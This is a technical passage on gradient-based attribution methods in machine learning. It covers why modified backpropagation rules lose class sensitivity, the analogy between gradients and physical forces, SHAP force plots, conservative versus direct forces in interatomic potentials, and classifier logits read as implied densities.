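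The signed attribution maps became more accurate without biases, but maps of absolute values did not improve much. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. The experiment compares two networks with different weights, so it cannot show what completeness alone contributes.

### Why many modified rules ignore later layers

A conserved sum also does not ensure that the attribution scores reflect the class being explained. Sixt and colleagues used the positive-only rule to explain the image network VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture, and obtained almost identical heatmaps.

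They trace this to the matrices that carry relevance backwards. Under the positive-only rule every entry is zero or positive, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 1/3 to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the split is 67 to 33 after one layer, about 52 to 48 after three and 50.2 to 49.8 after five. Starting at the second unit reverses these splits. The total relevance never changes, but after a few layers the split hardly depends on which unit the relevance started at.

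The calculation starts at the layer that distinguishes one class from another. Once the product of the matrices is close to rank 1, that layer can change only the scale or sign of the heatmap. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that meets certain conditions, so it does not cover every network. Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly because each filter covers a small area.

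Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images. Of the modified rules they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided it. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, which use the positive-only rule, converged, as did the commonly used version of LRP that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1. Larger weights prevented convergence but produced noisy maps. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it converged too when they removed this interaction. Gradient × input does not have the problem, and neither does the basic LRP rule where the two coincide.

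Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. It discards negative signals, which makes its backward pass nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both this method and the positive-only rule. In the paper's terms, both are negative filtering rules, which remove terms from the backward pass in a way that increases the dot product between the relevance and the layer's activations. This pulls the heatmap towards the input.

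The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer, many units and random weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. A unit is active only if its weight vector is within 90° of the input x. Once the rule has removed the negative signals, the remaining weight vectors are added with positive coefficients. Their components perpendicular to x cancel, so the sum points along x. The heatmap is therefore approximately a copy of the input, which explains why it looks sharp and why randomising the weights barely changes it.

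Zheng and colleagues defend these rules on this basis, arguing that the heatmap represents the input information the network uses in its decision and should not be read as a score for each pixel. But their theorem concerns random weights, and a random network has not learned to use any particular information. If its heatmap already shows the object's outline, then seeing that outline in a trained network's heatmap is weak evidence that the trained network relied on it.

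In a network with one hidden layer, guided backpropagation is the gradient of the sum of the hidden units with positive output weights. With many random units, this sum is approximately a constant times ‖x‖, the length of the input vector. The field therefore has a potential, but that potential would be approximately the same for every such network, apart from its scale.

### Normalisation and attention

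Transformers, the networks behind current language models, break the conserved sum in another way. Their normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their overall size, so doubling the input leaves the output almost unchanged. A simplified example is

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁/r, where r = √(x₁² + x₂²)

At (3,4), r is 5 and F is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient × input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The sum is zero at every input because F is homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the sum is then 0 × F.

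Treating r as a constant during the backward pass restores the sum. The backward signal at (3,4) is then (1/5, 0), and the scores are 0.6 and 0. Some researchers call such rules conservative propagation, meaning that they conserve relevance. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues preferred, works the same way.

Unlike the true gradient, whose potential is F, the repaired signal has no potential. It is (1/r, 0), whose first component changes with x₂ while its second is always 0, so it fails the mixed-partial test. Treating attention as constant has the same effect. In the earlier example, a word contributes av, its attention times its information, and treating a as constant gives the signal (0, a). The scores add up to av as required, but the signal has no potential because its circulation around the unit square is 1.

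Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue for using a "pullback" in place of the gradient. Apart from biases, a network's output at x can be written as W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) contains the gates, attention patterns and divisors for that input. The pullback is the row of W(x) for the chosen class. Its dot product with the input equals the class score, and computing it does not require differentiating W(x). For networks with ReLUs and max-pooling, the pullback equals the gradient.

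To get something different in those networks, they soften the ReLU gates in the backward pass, so that each gate's value rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input increases instead of jumping. With one hidden layer, the result is again the gradient of a smoothed network. It generally has no potential with more layers, because the soft gates in later layers are still computed from the activations of the original hard-gated network.

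They tested the substitution in four explanation procedures on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images and five main measures. The pullback did better than the gradient in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. On the convolutional networks, the pullback did better in 33 of 40 comparisons. On the transformer, where the pullback differs from the gradient even without softening, it did better in 13 of 20 comparisons and worse in five.

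One of the four procedures repeatedly moves the image a small distance in the direction of the softened pullback. After a few steps, features of the chosen class become visible, such as an ostrich's neck and beak in pictures without an ostrich. Small enough steps along the gradient would increase F. The softened pullback is generally not the gradient of any function, yet its steps produced clearer images than the gradient's did, and the procedure beat gradient ascent in 14 of 15 comparisons. A field without a potential can therefore do better on these benchmarks than a field with one.

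## What the comparison with force gets right and wrong

People who explain model predictions often describe features as forces that push an output up or down. Part of this comparison is exact. Just as a force does work only when something moves, a gradient accounts for a change in output only when the input changes. For a small change Δx, the output rises by approximately

∇F · Δx = ∂F/∂x₁ Δx₁ + … + ∂F/∂xₙ Δxₙ

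Each term on the right has the units of the output, just as newtons times metres give joules. A partial derivative alone has the units of the output divided by the units of its feature, so its size depends on the units used to record that feature.

Suppose a model estimates house prices. Near one house, the estimate falls by $5,000 for each extra kilometre from the city centre and rises by $3,000 for each extra square metre of floor. Ranking the inputs by the size of their gradients puts distance first. If we record distance in metres instead, its derivative shrinks from −5,000 to −5 and floor area comes first, even though the model's estimates haven't changed. The product of derivative and change is the same in either unit, because an extra 2 kilometres lowers the estimate by 5,000 × 2 = $10,000 and an extra 2,000 metres lowers it by 5 × 2,000 = $10,000. Integrated gradients adds up such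 products, so its attributions are also in dollars, the unit of the output.

All the components of a physical force are in newtons. In the house model, one component of the gradient is in dollars per kilometre and the other in dollars per square metre, so the length of the gradient vector has no clear meaning. Gradients with respect to pixels are closer to the physical case, since pixels share a brightness scale.

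### Direction and motion

People often read the gradient as the direction in which the output rises fastest. "Fastest" here means the largest rise per unit of distance, so the direction depends on how one measures the distance between two inputs. If the gradient is (3, 1), a small step (a, b) raises the output by 3a + b. The best step of length 1 is different for each measure of length:

| Length of the step (a, b) | Best step of length 1 | Rise in output |
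|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, √(a² + b²) | (3, 1)/√10, about (0.95, 0.32) | √10, about 3.16 |
| Largest change in any coordinate | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Sum of the changes in all coordinates | (1, 0) | 3 |

Only the Euclidean step is parallel to the gradient. The largest-coordinate measure is suitable when each pixel can change by up to a fixed amount, and the sum is suitable when the total change across pixels is limited. The gradient does not determine which measure to use.

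In physics, an object's acceleration depends on its mass as well as the force on it. An oxygen atom is about 16 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, so the same force accelerates it about one-sixteenth as much. If two atoms with masses 3 and 1 start from rest and forces of 3 and 1 act on them along a line, they accelerate equally. Their joint motion is then in the direction (1, 1), although the force vector is (3, 1).

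A photograph does not move at all when a network classifies it. Someone has to add an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly changes the input, for example by the rule

x ← x + η∇F(x)

where η is a small number. Samplers that follow the gradient of a log-density also move inputs. Under the rule above, the input stops wherever the gradient is zero, whereas a stone keeps its velocity when the force on it disappears. A ball sinking through honey is a better picture, because its speed depends directly on the force.

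The comparison with work can hold even if the gradient causes no motion. Gravity does work on a box along whatever route a person carries it. Similarly, integrated gradients uses a line that a person chose, and the gradient need not point along that line.

### Separate forces and separate features

When several forces act on a body, physicists compute the work each one does. For the box on the ramp, gravity did −196 joules of work on the way up and friction did −80. Dividing gravity's work between two coordinate axes would be less useful, because rotating the axes would change the division without changing anything about the box.

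An output that is a sum of terms is the counterpart of several forces acting together. For example, F = x₁x₂ + x₃² increases by 5 from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to the input (1, 1, 2). Each term has its own gradient, so by the gradient theorem x₁x₂ contributes 1 and x₃² contributes 4 on every path. Only x₃ appears in the second term, and it appears nowhere else, so its share is also 4. The remaining 1 belongs jointly to x₁ and x₂, and how it is divided between them still depends on the path.

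The terms have to reflect how the model works. The product x₁x₂ also equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, whose terms contribute 2.25 and −0.25 at (2, 1). Nothing about the function makes either form better. A division into terms is more informative when the model computes them separately, as an ensemble of decision trees does before adding up their outputs.

### A strong push can be a small contribution

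A floor pushes up on a heavy box with a large force but does no work while the box stays still. Similarly, a large derivative is a poor guide to how much a feature contributed. For example, the product F = x₁x₂x₃ equals 8 at the input (1, 2, 4).

| | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 8/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 5/2 | 9/2 |

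The smallest factor has the largest derivative because the two larger factors multiply any change in it. Raising it by 0.1 adds 0.8 to the output, while raising the largest factor by 0.1 adds only 0.2. Integrated gradients from zero gives all three factors equal shares, because the average gradient along the line is a third of the final gradient, and multiplying each factor's average derivative by its value gives the same result.

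With a baseline of zero, all three factors are equally necessary, because the product is 0 if any of them is 0. Someone who feels that the 4 did more than the 1, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, is comparing each factor with 1. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), the output rises by 7, and the first factor gets none of that rise while the third gets the most.

### SHAP force plots

SHAP is a software library that computes Shapley values for a model's features, and its force plot draws each value as an arrow-shaped bar. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of plot in Prescience, a system that predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low in the next five minutes. Purple features "push the risk higher (to the right)" and green ones push it lower. The wording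 has spread through medicine. For example, a force plot caption in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* describes features as "pushing the prediction towards mortality".

The SHAP documentation describes its force plot as an "additive force layout". The plot's bars start from a base value, normally the model's expected output, and their signed lengths add up to the difference between the base value and the prediction. Each bar's length corresponds to work rather than force, because it is an average difference between model outputs, and a force would correspond to a derivative.

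The scale of the plot needs some care. For classifiers, the bars are often in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, and one of the Prescience displays shows this directly:

0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.4 (low tidal volume) × 1.9 (high body mass index) × 1.2 (other factors) ≈ 2.4

The patient's odds of low blood oxygen are therefore 2.4 times the typical odds. SHAP has an option that labels the axis with probabilities instead of log-odds but leaves the bars unchanged. A bar of length 1 can then represent a rise from 50% to 73% or from 95% to 98%.

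An upward bar means that the feature raised the output relative to the base value, on average over the orders in which the features could take their values. Increasing the feature further may still lower the output. For F(x) = x(3 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the bar has length +2, but the slope at 2 is −1, so a small increase in x lowers the output. The bar's length can also differ from how far the output would fall without the feature. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), each feature's bar has length 1/2, but returning either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1.

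Showing attributions as side-by-side bars also hides interactions between features. *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising interactions, warns that when variables are highly correlated, their combined influence may be assigned to one of them or split between them. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, plots the contributions for one Titanic passenger under ten random orderings of the features, which shows variation that the average alone hides.

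A doctor may want to know how a change in blood pressure would change a model's prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that SHAP values can show this only if the model has no strong interactions. Even without interactions, the values can be unstable when the function is complicated. Günther and colleagues want explanation providers to attach a card listing which conclusions are valid for that model, because users cannot work this out from the explanation alone.

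The most serious mistake is to read a feature's attribution as the effect that changing the feature would have in the real world. SHAP's documentation warns against this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every feature.

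| Feature | Relationship with renewal in the model | True causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs the customer reported | Positive | None |
| Size of discount | Negative | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter and report more bugs, and they also renew more often. The SHAP values describe the model correctly, and the model predicts well, but a company that added bugs to its product would lose customers.

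Scott Lundberg co-wrote both this warning and the more optimistic Prescience paper. In the latter, Lundberg and colleagues noted that 20% of the risk prediction came from drugs and settings that anaesthesiologists control, and inferred that a large portion of the predicted events may be preventable. That 20% share cannot establish this without evidence about what causes the events.

Prescience helped five anaesthesiologists make better predictions about the next five minutes of recorded surgeries, raising the area under their ROC curve from 0.66 to 0.78. But they saw the predicted risk together with its explanation, and the system alone reached 0.81, so the improvement may have come entirely from the risk figure.

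### Attributions based on flux

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions*, borrow a different part of vector calculus. They want to avoid choosing a baseline or a path, so they look at how the gradient field flows in and out of a small sphere around the input. The divergence of the gradient field is

∂²F/∂x₁² + … + ∂²F/∂xₙ²

Divergence measures a vector field's net outward flow per unit of volume near a point. The flux through a surface is the integral of the field's outward component over that surface. By the divergence theorem, the divergence integrated over a region equals the flux through its whole boundary. Li and colleagues can therefore replace second derivatives inside a sphere, which take a lot of computation, with first derivatives on its surface.

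However, total flux cannot measure contributions. For F = 3x₁ + x₂, every second derivative is zero and the flow into one side of the sphere cancels the flow out of the other, so the total flux is zero even though both inputs affect the output. Li and colleagues keep only the negative flux, from the part of the sphere where moving outwards lowers the output, to find what would make the predicted class less likely. This avoids the cancellation, but the divergence theorem requires a closed surface, and that part of the sphere is not closed. Flux therefore motivates the method but doesn't prove that its scores are contributions.

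The algorithm looks for a nearby point x̃ with a lower output. It computes the gradient g at a random point near the input x, then steps from x against g by a small amount ε. Each feature's score is its derivative at x̃ times xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, added up over 1, 10 or 20 such points. In the theoretical version the step follows g itself, scaled to length ε. In the practical version it follows only the signs of g, which Li and colleagues introduced to spread the points more evenly. For a linear function with gradient (3, 1), this changes the scores:

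| Step from x to x̃ | Scores | Sum | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ε(3, 1)/√10 | ε(9, 1)/√10 | √10 ε | 90 to 10 |
| −ε(1, 1) | ε(3, 1) | 4ε | 75 to 25 |

The sums are ε times the Euclidean and largest-coordinate rises found earlier for the same gradient. Switching to signs therefore changes both how distance is measured and how the sum is divided between the features. For a linear function, the practical version returns ε times the absolute gradient, which is a plain saliency map.

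The method also has an implicit baseline, x̃. Multiplying the gradient at x̃ by x − x̃ is a one-step approximation to integrated gradients with that baseline, and Li and colleagues note the link to a first-order Taylor expansion around x̃. The model and ε determine x̃, so the user does not have to choose a baseline image.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks. One measure restores pixels in order of their scores and records how quickly the class probability recovers. On InceptionV3, the method scored 0.544 with one point and 0.625 with twenty, against 0.375 for integrated gradients. The reverse measure deletes pixels, and lower scores are better. Here the method did worse with twenty points (0.068) than with one (0.048), but both scores were better than the 0.122 for integrated gradients. Both measures assess only the order of the pixels, so they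 do not test whether the scores can be interpreted as flux.

### Networks whose gradient is a physical force

In chemistry and materials science, the gradient of a network can literally be a force. A machine-learned interatomic potential takes the positions of a group of atoms and returns their potential energy V, which it has learned from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. If rⱼ is the position of atom j, the force on that atom is

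fⱼ = −∂V/∂rⱼ

Backpropagation computes this derivative the same way it computes a saliency map. Here the inputs are positions in ordinary space, which has a natural measure of distance, and the atoms have masses and move according to Newton's laws.

Even so, the potential alone does not determine how much of an energy change to attribute to each atom's movement. Suppose a spring joins two atoms on a line, with energy V = (x₂ − x₁)²/2, where x₁ and x₂ are their displacements from rest. Both atoms move from 0 to 1, so the energy is 0 at the start and at the end. If they move together, the spring does no work on either. If atom 1 moves first, the spring does −1/2 of work on it and then +1/2 on atom 2. In a simulation, the atoms follow one definite path, which determines how the energy change is divided.

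These networks usually estimate the energy as a sum of one term per atom, as Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti explain in *The dark side of the forces* (2024). The change in each term is the same on every path. But each term also depends on the positions of neighbouring atoms, so its change differs from the work done on its own atom.

### Predicting forces without a potential

Several recent models predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, with no guarantee that a potential exists. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that computing forces from a gradient takes two to three times as much computation as predicting them directly. It also reports that direct models sometimes have lower errors on benchmarks, plausibly because they can fit the forces independently of the energy. In tests on water by Bigi and colleagues, the direct version of their network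 had a force error about 30% higher than the conservative version, although they note that direct models can compete with more training data.

Bigi and colleagues measure how far a model departs from having a potential with the mixed-partial test. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of every force component with respect to every coordinate. For a conservative force J is symmetric, so they compute

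λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for a conservative force and 1 for a force with no conservative component. For the force (5y, 10x), which failed the test in the introduction, λ is about 0.32. The direct models had much smaller values on water, from 0.004 for the network that Bigi and colleagues trained to 0.032 for a less accurate one. ORB, a general-purpose model for materials, had 0.015.

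These averages don't show that the asymmetric part is nearly as large as the whole interaction for pairs of atoms far apart. Its effect on slow, collective movements can therefore be larger than the overall λ suggests.

Bigi and colleagues also rotated and deformed one water molecule, returned it to its starting position and added up the work. The total was zero to machine precision for the conservative models, 15 milli-electronvolts for ORB and 132 for their own direct model, even though the direct model had a lower λ than ORB. The result depends on the choice of loop, so they put more weight on simulation results.

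An isolated group of atoms should keep its total energy, and in simulations with conservative models the temperature fluctuated around its initial value. With the study's direct model, it rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond, and with ORB it rose about ten times faster. A simulation takes many thousands of steps, so small amounts of spurious work accumulate. Nothing accumulates this way in a heatmap for a single image, which is one reason a non-zero circulation is less damaging there.

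Chemists often control temperature with a thermostat, an extra rule that adjusts the atoms' velocities. A local thermostat acts on each atom separately, and a global one adjusts them all in concert. At a target of 300 kelvin, Bigi and colleagues found the following deviations:

| Thermostat and response time | Their direct model | ORB |
|---|---|---|
| Local, 1,000 femtoseconds | +12.8 | +51.0 |
| Local, 10 femtoseconds | +0.1 | +0.4 |
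| Global, 10 femtoseconds, all atoms | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Same, hydrogen only | −4.4 | +36.2 |
| Same, oxygen only | +9.9 | −70 |

The fast local thermostat corrects the temperature but slows the diffusion of molecules by a factor of about 5, so the simulation has to run longer and loses the speed advantage of predicting forces directly. The global thermostat keeps the average temperature correct, but hydrogen and oxygen settle at different temperatures, which should not happen in equilibrium.

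Direct models were also less reliable at finding a stable arrangement of atoms. On liquid water, ORB converged in 9% of attempts, against 83% and 88% for two conservative general-purpose models. Those models differ from ORB in other ways too, so the fairer comparison is between the two versions of the network that Bigi and colleagues trained. The direct version converged in 52% of attempts and the conservative version in 58%. An accurate direct model can therefore work for this task, although its forces may keep driving the atoms around a loop instead of letting them settle.

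Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. They first train a network on direct forces, which takes little compute, and then fine-tune its energy output so that the gradient also gives accurate forces. This took about a third of the time needed to train a conservative model from scratch. The simulation moves the atoms using direct forces at every step and, every eighth step, adds a correction based on the difference between the conservative and direct forces. Its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation. It took about 20% longer than using direct forces alone, whereas using conservative forces at every step took over 90% longer. Correcting only every sixteenth step made the simulation unstable.

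*Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops the same approach, training the direct forces to imitate a conservative model and rewinding the simulation when the two occasionally disagree. Direct prediction can also be conservative. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) points out that designers can build the constraint into the model.

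A model's forces can have a potential even if they don't match the model's energy. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) compares two toy models of a two-atom molecule that have identical forces. In model A, the forces are the exact gradient of the model's energy. Model B's energy is more accurate but does not match its forces. A scores 1.00 on a consistency test and B scores 0.43, and the paper calls B non-conservative. But B's forces are the same as A's, so A's energy is a potential for them, and a simulation driven by the forces alone would be the same for both models. Similarly, the average gradient of a classifier has a potential P that usually differs from F.

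Computing forces as a gradient does not always conserve energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tests a network in which each atom interacts only with its k nearest neighbours. When atoms move and the list of neighbours changes, the energy can jump, and the gradient on either side does not include the jump. As a result, the simulated energy drifted. Replacing the neighbour list with a differentiable version fixed the problem. Integrating the gradient of a decision tree misses the changes in its output for the same reason.

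## Classifier gradients as forces towards likely inputs

A classifier's gradient can act as a force in a statistical sense. If the score for a class is the logarithm of how likely an image is among images of that class, the score's gradient points towards more likely images. A standard sampling procedure uses this gradient to move an image towards them.

### Class scores as log-densities

A classifier computes a score f_c(x), called a logit, for each class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

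p(c|x) = exp f_c(x) / Σₖ exp f_k(x)

Ordinary training depends only on these probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, point out that the same logits also define a joint density over inputs and classes:

p(x, c) = exp f_c(x) / Z

The constant Z makes the density integrate to 1 and is finite if pixel values have a limited range. Dividing p(x, c) by its sum over the classes cancels Z and gives the softmax, so this interpretation is consistent with the predictions of any softmax classifier.

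Among inputs of class c, the density p(x|c) is proportional to exp f_c(x). Its logarithm is f_c(x) plus a constant that does not depend on x, so

∇ log p(x|c) = ∇f_c(x)

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-density the "score", which is a different use of the word from a class score. In physical terms, −f_c is the potential energy and ∇f_c is the force. Langevin dynamics applies this force repeatedly and adds noise:

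x ← x + (α/2) ∇f_c(x) + ε

Here α is a small step size, and ε contains one random number per feature, each drawn with mean 0 and variance α. The gradient pushes the input towards higher density, and the noise stops it from settling at one peak. With small steps and enough time, the process visits inputs roughly in proportion to their density.

For example, if f_c = −x²/2, the force is −x, like a spring pulling towards 0. With α = 0.1, each step moves x 5% of the way to 0 and then adds noise. The positions end up in a bell curve with variance of about 1.03, close to the true value of 1. Without noise, x would slide to 0. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that visualisations that change an image to maximise a logit also follow the gradient without noise, so they find the peaks of the implied density.

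The total attribution, f_c(x) − f_c(b), is the logarithm of the ratio of the implied density at the input to that at the baseline. A total of 5 means that the input is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the baseline under this density. Integrated gradients divides this log-ratio among the pixels in a way that depends on the path.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network to fit both the classes and the density of CIFAR-10 images. It classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for a similar network trained only to classify, and it could generate images by Langevin dynamics. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to fit the density, so its implied density may be very different from the distribution of real images.

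### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret show that a classifier's predictions do not determine its implied density. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp g(x), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∇g.

Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, A and B, with logits x₁ and −x₁, and let g = 100x₂.

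| Gradient of | Original classifier | After adding 100x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit A | (1, 0) | (1, 100) |
| Logit B | (−1, 0) | (−1, 100) |
| Logit A minus logit B | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)) in both cases, so x₂ has no effect on the prediction. But integrated gradients for the new logit A, from (0,0) to (1,1), gives x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 100. These shares are correct for the logit but misleading about the decision. Every path gives the same shares, because the new logit is additive. The dummy axiom does not rule out these shares either, because the logit depends on x₂.

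The density reading shows where g goes. Each logit's gradient has two parts:

∇f_c(x) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c|x)

The first part is the same for every class and points towards inputs that are more likely overall. The second points towards inputs that the classifier assigns more confidently to class c. Adding g changes only the first part.

Some quantities are therefore immune to the shift:

- The difference between two logits, f_A − f_B, is the logarithm of p(A|x)/p(B|x), so its gradient concerns the choice between A and B.
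- A logit minus the average of all the logits is also immune, because g cancels in the subtraction.
- The probabilities, their logarithms and the cross-entropy loss, −log p(c|x), do not change, so neither do their gradients.

A two-class network with a single sigmoid output avoids the problem because its only logit is already the log-odds. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) computes attributions from log-probabilities, but does so to connect the attributions with training. It notes that logits are more commonly used.

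The same freedom affects class activation maps, which sum a network's internal feature maps, weighted by its last layer. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that adding the same constant to one feature map's weight for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes that feature stand out in the heatmap. To avoid this, the paper computes the heatmap from a separate branch with sigmoid outputs.

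A large shift is unlikely to arise in some common kinds of training. In the last layer, the gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class's weights sum to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of those weights at its small initial value, and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights, reduces it further. The logits then average nearly zero, so subtracting their average, which would remove any shared shift, barely changes them. This argument fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately. Subtracting the average logit before computing an attribution removes the doubt and takes little extra computation.

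### Gradients after the softmax

The shift does not change gradients of the loss, but Srinivas and Fleuret argue separately against relying on them. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its slope by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 100. Two classifiers can therefore make almost identical predictions but have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that both the loss and its gradient are close to zero for confident predictions, so a little noise from training can dominate the gradient.

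After integration, such a ripple changes the total by at most 2ε, but it can change the individual shares by much more. For example, the ripple 0.001 sin(100,000(x₁ − x₂)) is zero all along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), but its partial derivatives there are 100 and −100. With integrated gradients, the ripple therefore adds 100 to the share of x₁ and subtracts 100 from the share of x₂, while the total stays the same.

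The accuracy of these gradients matters for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. To steer one towards a class, users can add a classifier's ∇ log p(c|x) to the diffusion model's estimate of ∇ log p(x), as in the two-part formula above. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) prove in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* that a classifier's probabilities can approach the true probabilities without its gradients approaching the true gradients.

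They demonstrated this with 50 features and two classes, where the true probability of one class depended only on the first feature. They then multiplied that probability by 1 + δ sin(nx₁) over part of the input space. The probability error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the modified probabilities from the true ones, and the gradient error is the mean squared difference between the modified and true gradients.

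| Size of ripple, δ | Error in probabilities, n = 10 to n = 1,000 | Error in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.002 to 0.0000002 | Stays near 0.343 |
| 1/√n | 0.02 to 0.002 | Rises from about 4 to about 300 |

Smoothness rules out this failure. Sahu and colleagues prove that if the classifier meets the same smoothness conditions as the true probabilities, a KL divergence of ε² limits the gradient error to roughly dε, where d is the number of features. Reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this bound by a factor of only about 10, and they show that this rate cannot be improved. They caution that typical deep networks may not meet the conditions.

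### Training the implied density

If predictions do not determine logit gradients, it is puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object in a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they do so because the implied density p(x|c) happens to resemble the real distribution of images in each class. To test this, they trained networks to have better or worse implied densities and compared the networks' gradients.

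They improved the density with score-matching, which minimises the average squared distance between ∇f_c and the gradient of the real log-density. Nobody knows the latter, but integration by parts removes it from the problem. What remains is to minimise the average, over real images, of

∂²f_c/∂x₁² + … + ∂²f_c/∂xₙ² + ½‖∇f_c‖²

The score-matching loss is low where the logit has a peak, because the gradient there is zero and the second derivatives are negative. To avoid computing second derivatives, the researchers compared the logit at each image with the logit at a slightly noisy copy. They also added a penalty that stops the peaks from becoming infinitely sharp. "Anti-score-matching" instead raises the second derivatives, up to a fixed limit. A fourth network had only a penalty on the length of its gradient.

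All four networks were 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Srinivas and Fleuret generated images from each network by following its gradient from random starting points and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
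| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic. The ordinary network also gave a higher implied density to noisy images than to real ones, the reverse of what a good density model should do. Score-matching and the gradient penalty reduced this problem, and anti-score-matching made it worse.

To measure how well the gradients work as explanations, the paper replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value and recorded the classifier's accuracy. If those pixels are unimportant, accuracy should stay high. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers. The order was similar on CIFAR-10.

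The score-matched network might have done better only because it tolerates altered images. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used all four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to remove, but tested every choice on the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at predicting which pixels it did not need.

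This result supports the link between density and useful gradients. However, the best explanations of the ordinary network came from other networks, so they cannot depend on anything specific to how the ordinary network works. They probably scored well on the test because they located the object, which any competent classifier needs.

The evidence that density is the cause is weaker. The gradient penalty does not explicitly train a density, yet it produced better images than score-matching with a smaller loss of accuracy, so smoothness may matter instead. The benefit of score-matching also depended on its settings. Across 20 combinations, the share of recognised images ranged from 0.97% to 85.64%, and seven combinations did worse than ordinary training. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. For people who must use these gradients, they recommend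 networks trained with one of the two helpful methods. They leave open why ordinary training would produce a good implied density.

### Recognisable gradients in robust classifiers

Adversarial training makes a classifier robust by training it on images altered, within a small limit, to increase its loss as much as possible. The gradients of such classifiers often outline objects clearly and look much less noisy than those of standard classifiers.

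*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains this using the data manifold, the surface of realistic images. At any image on this surface, the gradient has one part along the surface and one part, ∇f⊥, perpendicular to it. If we add a little random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, the output's average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖², of which the noise perpendicular to the surface contributes σ²‖∇f⊥‖². If perpendicular noise barely changes the output, the network's gradient must lie almost along the surface, so it looks like a change from one realistic image to another.

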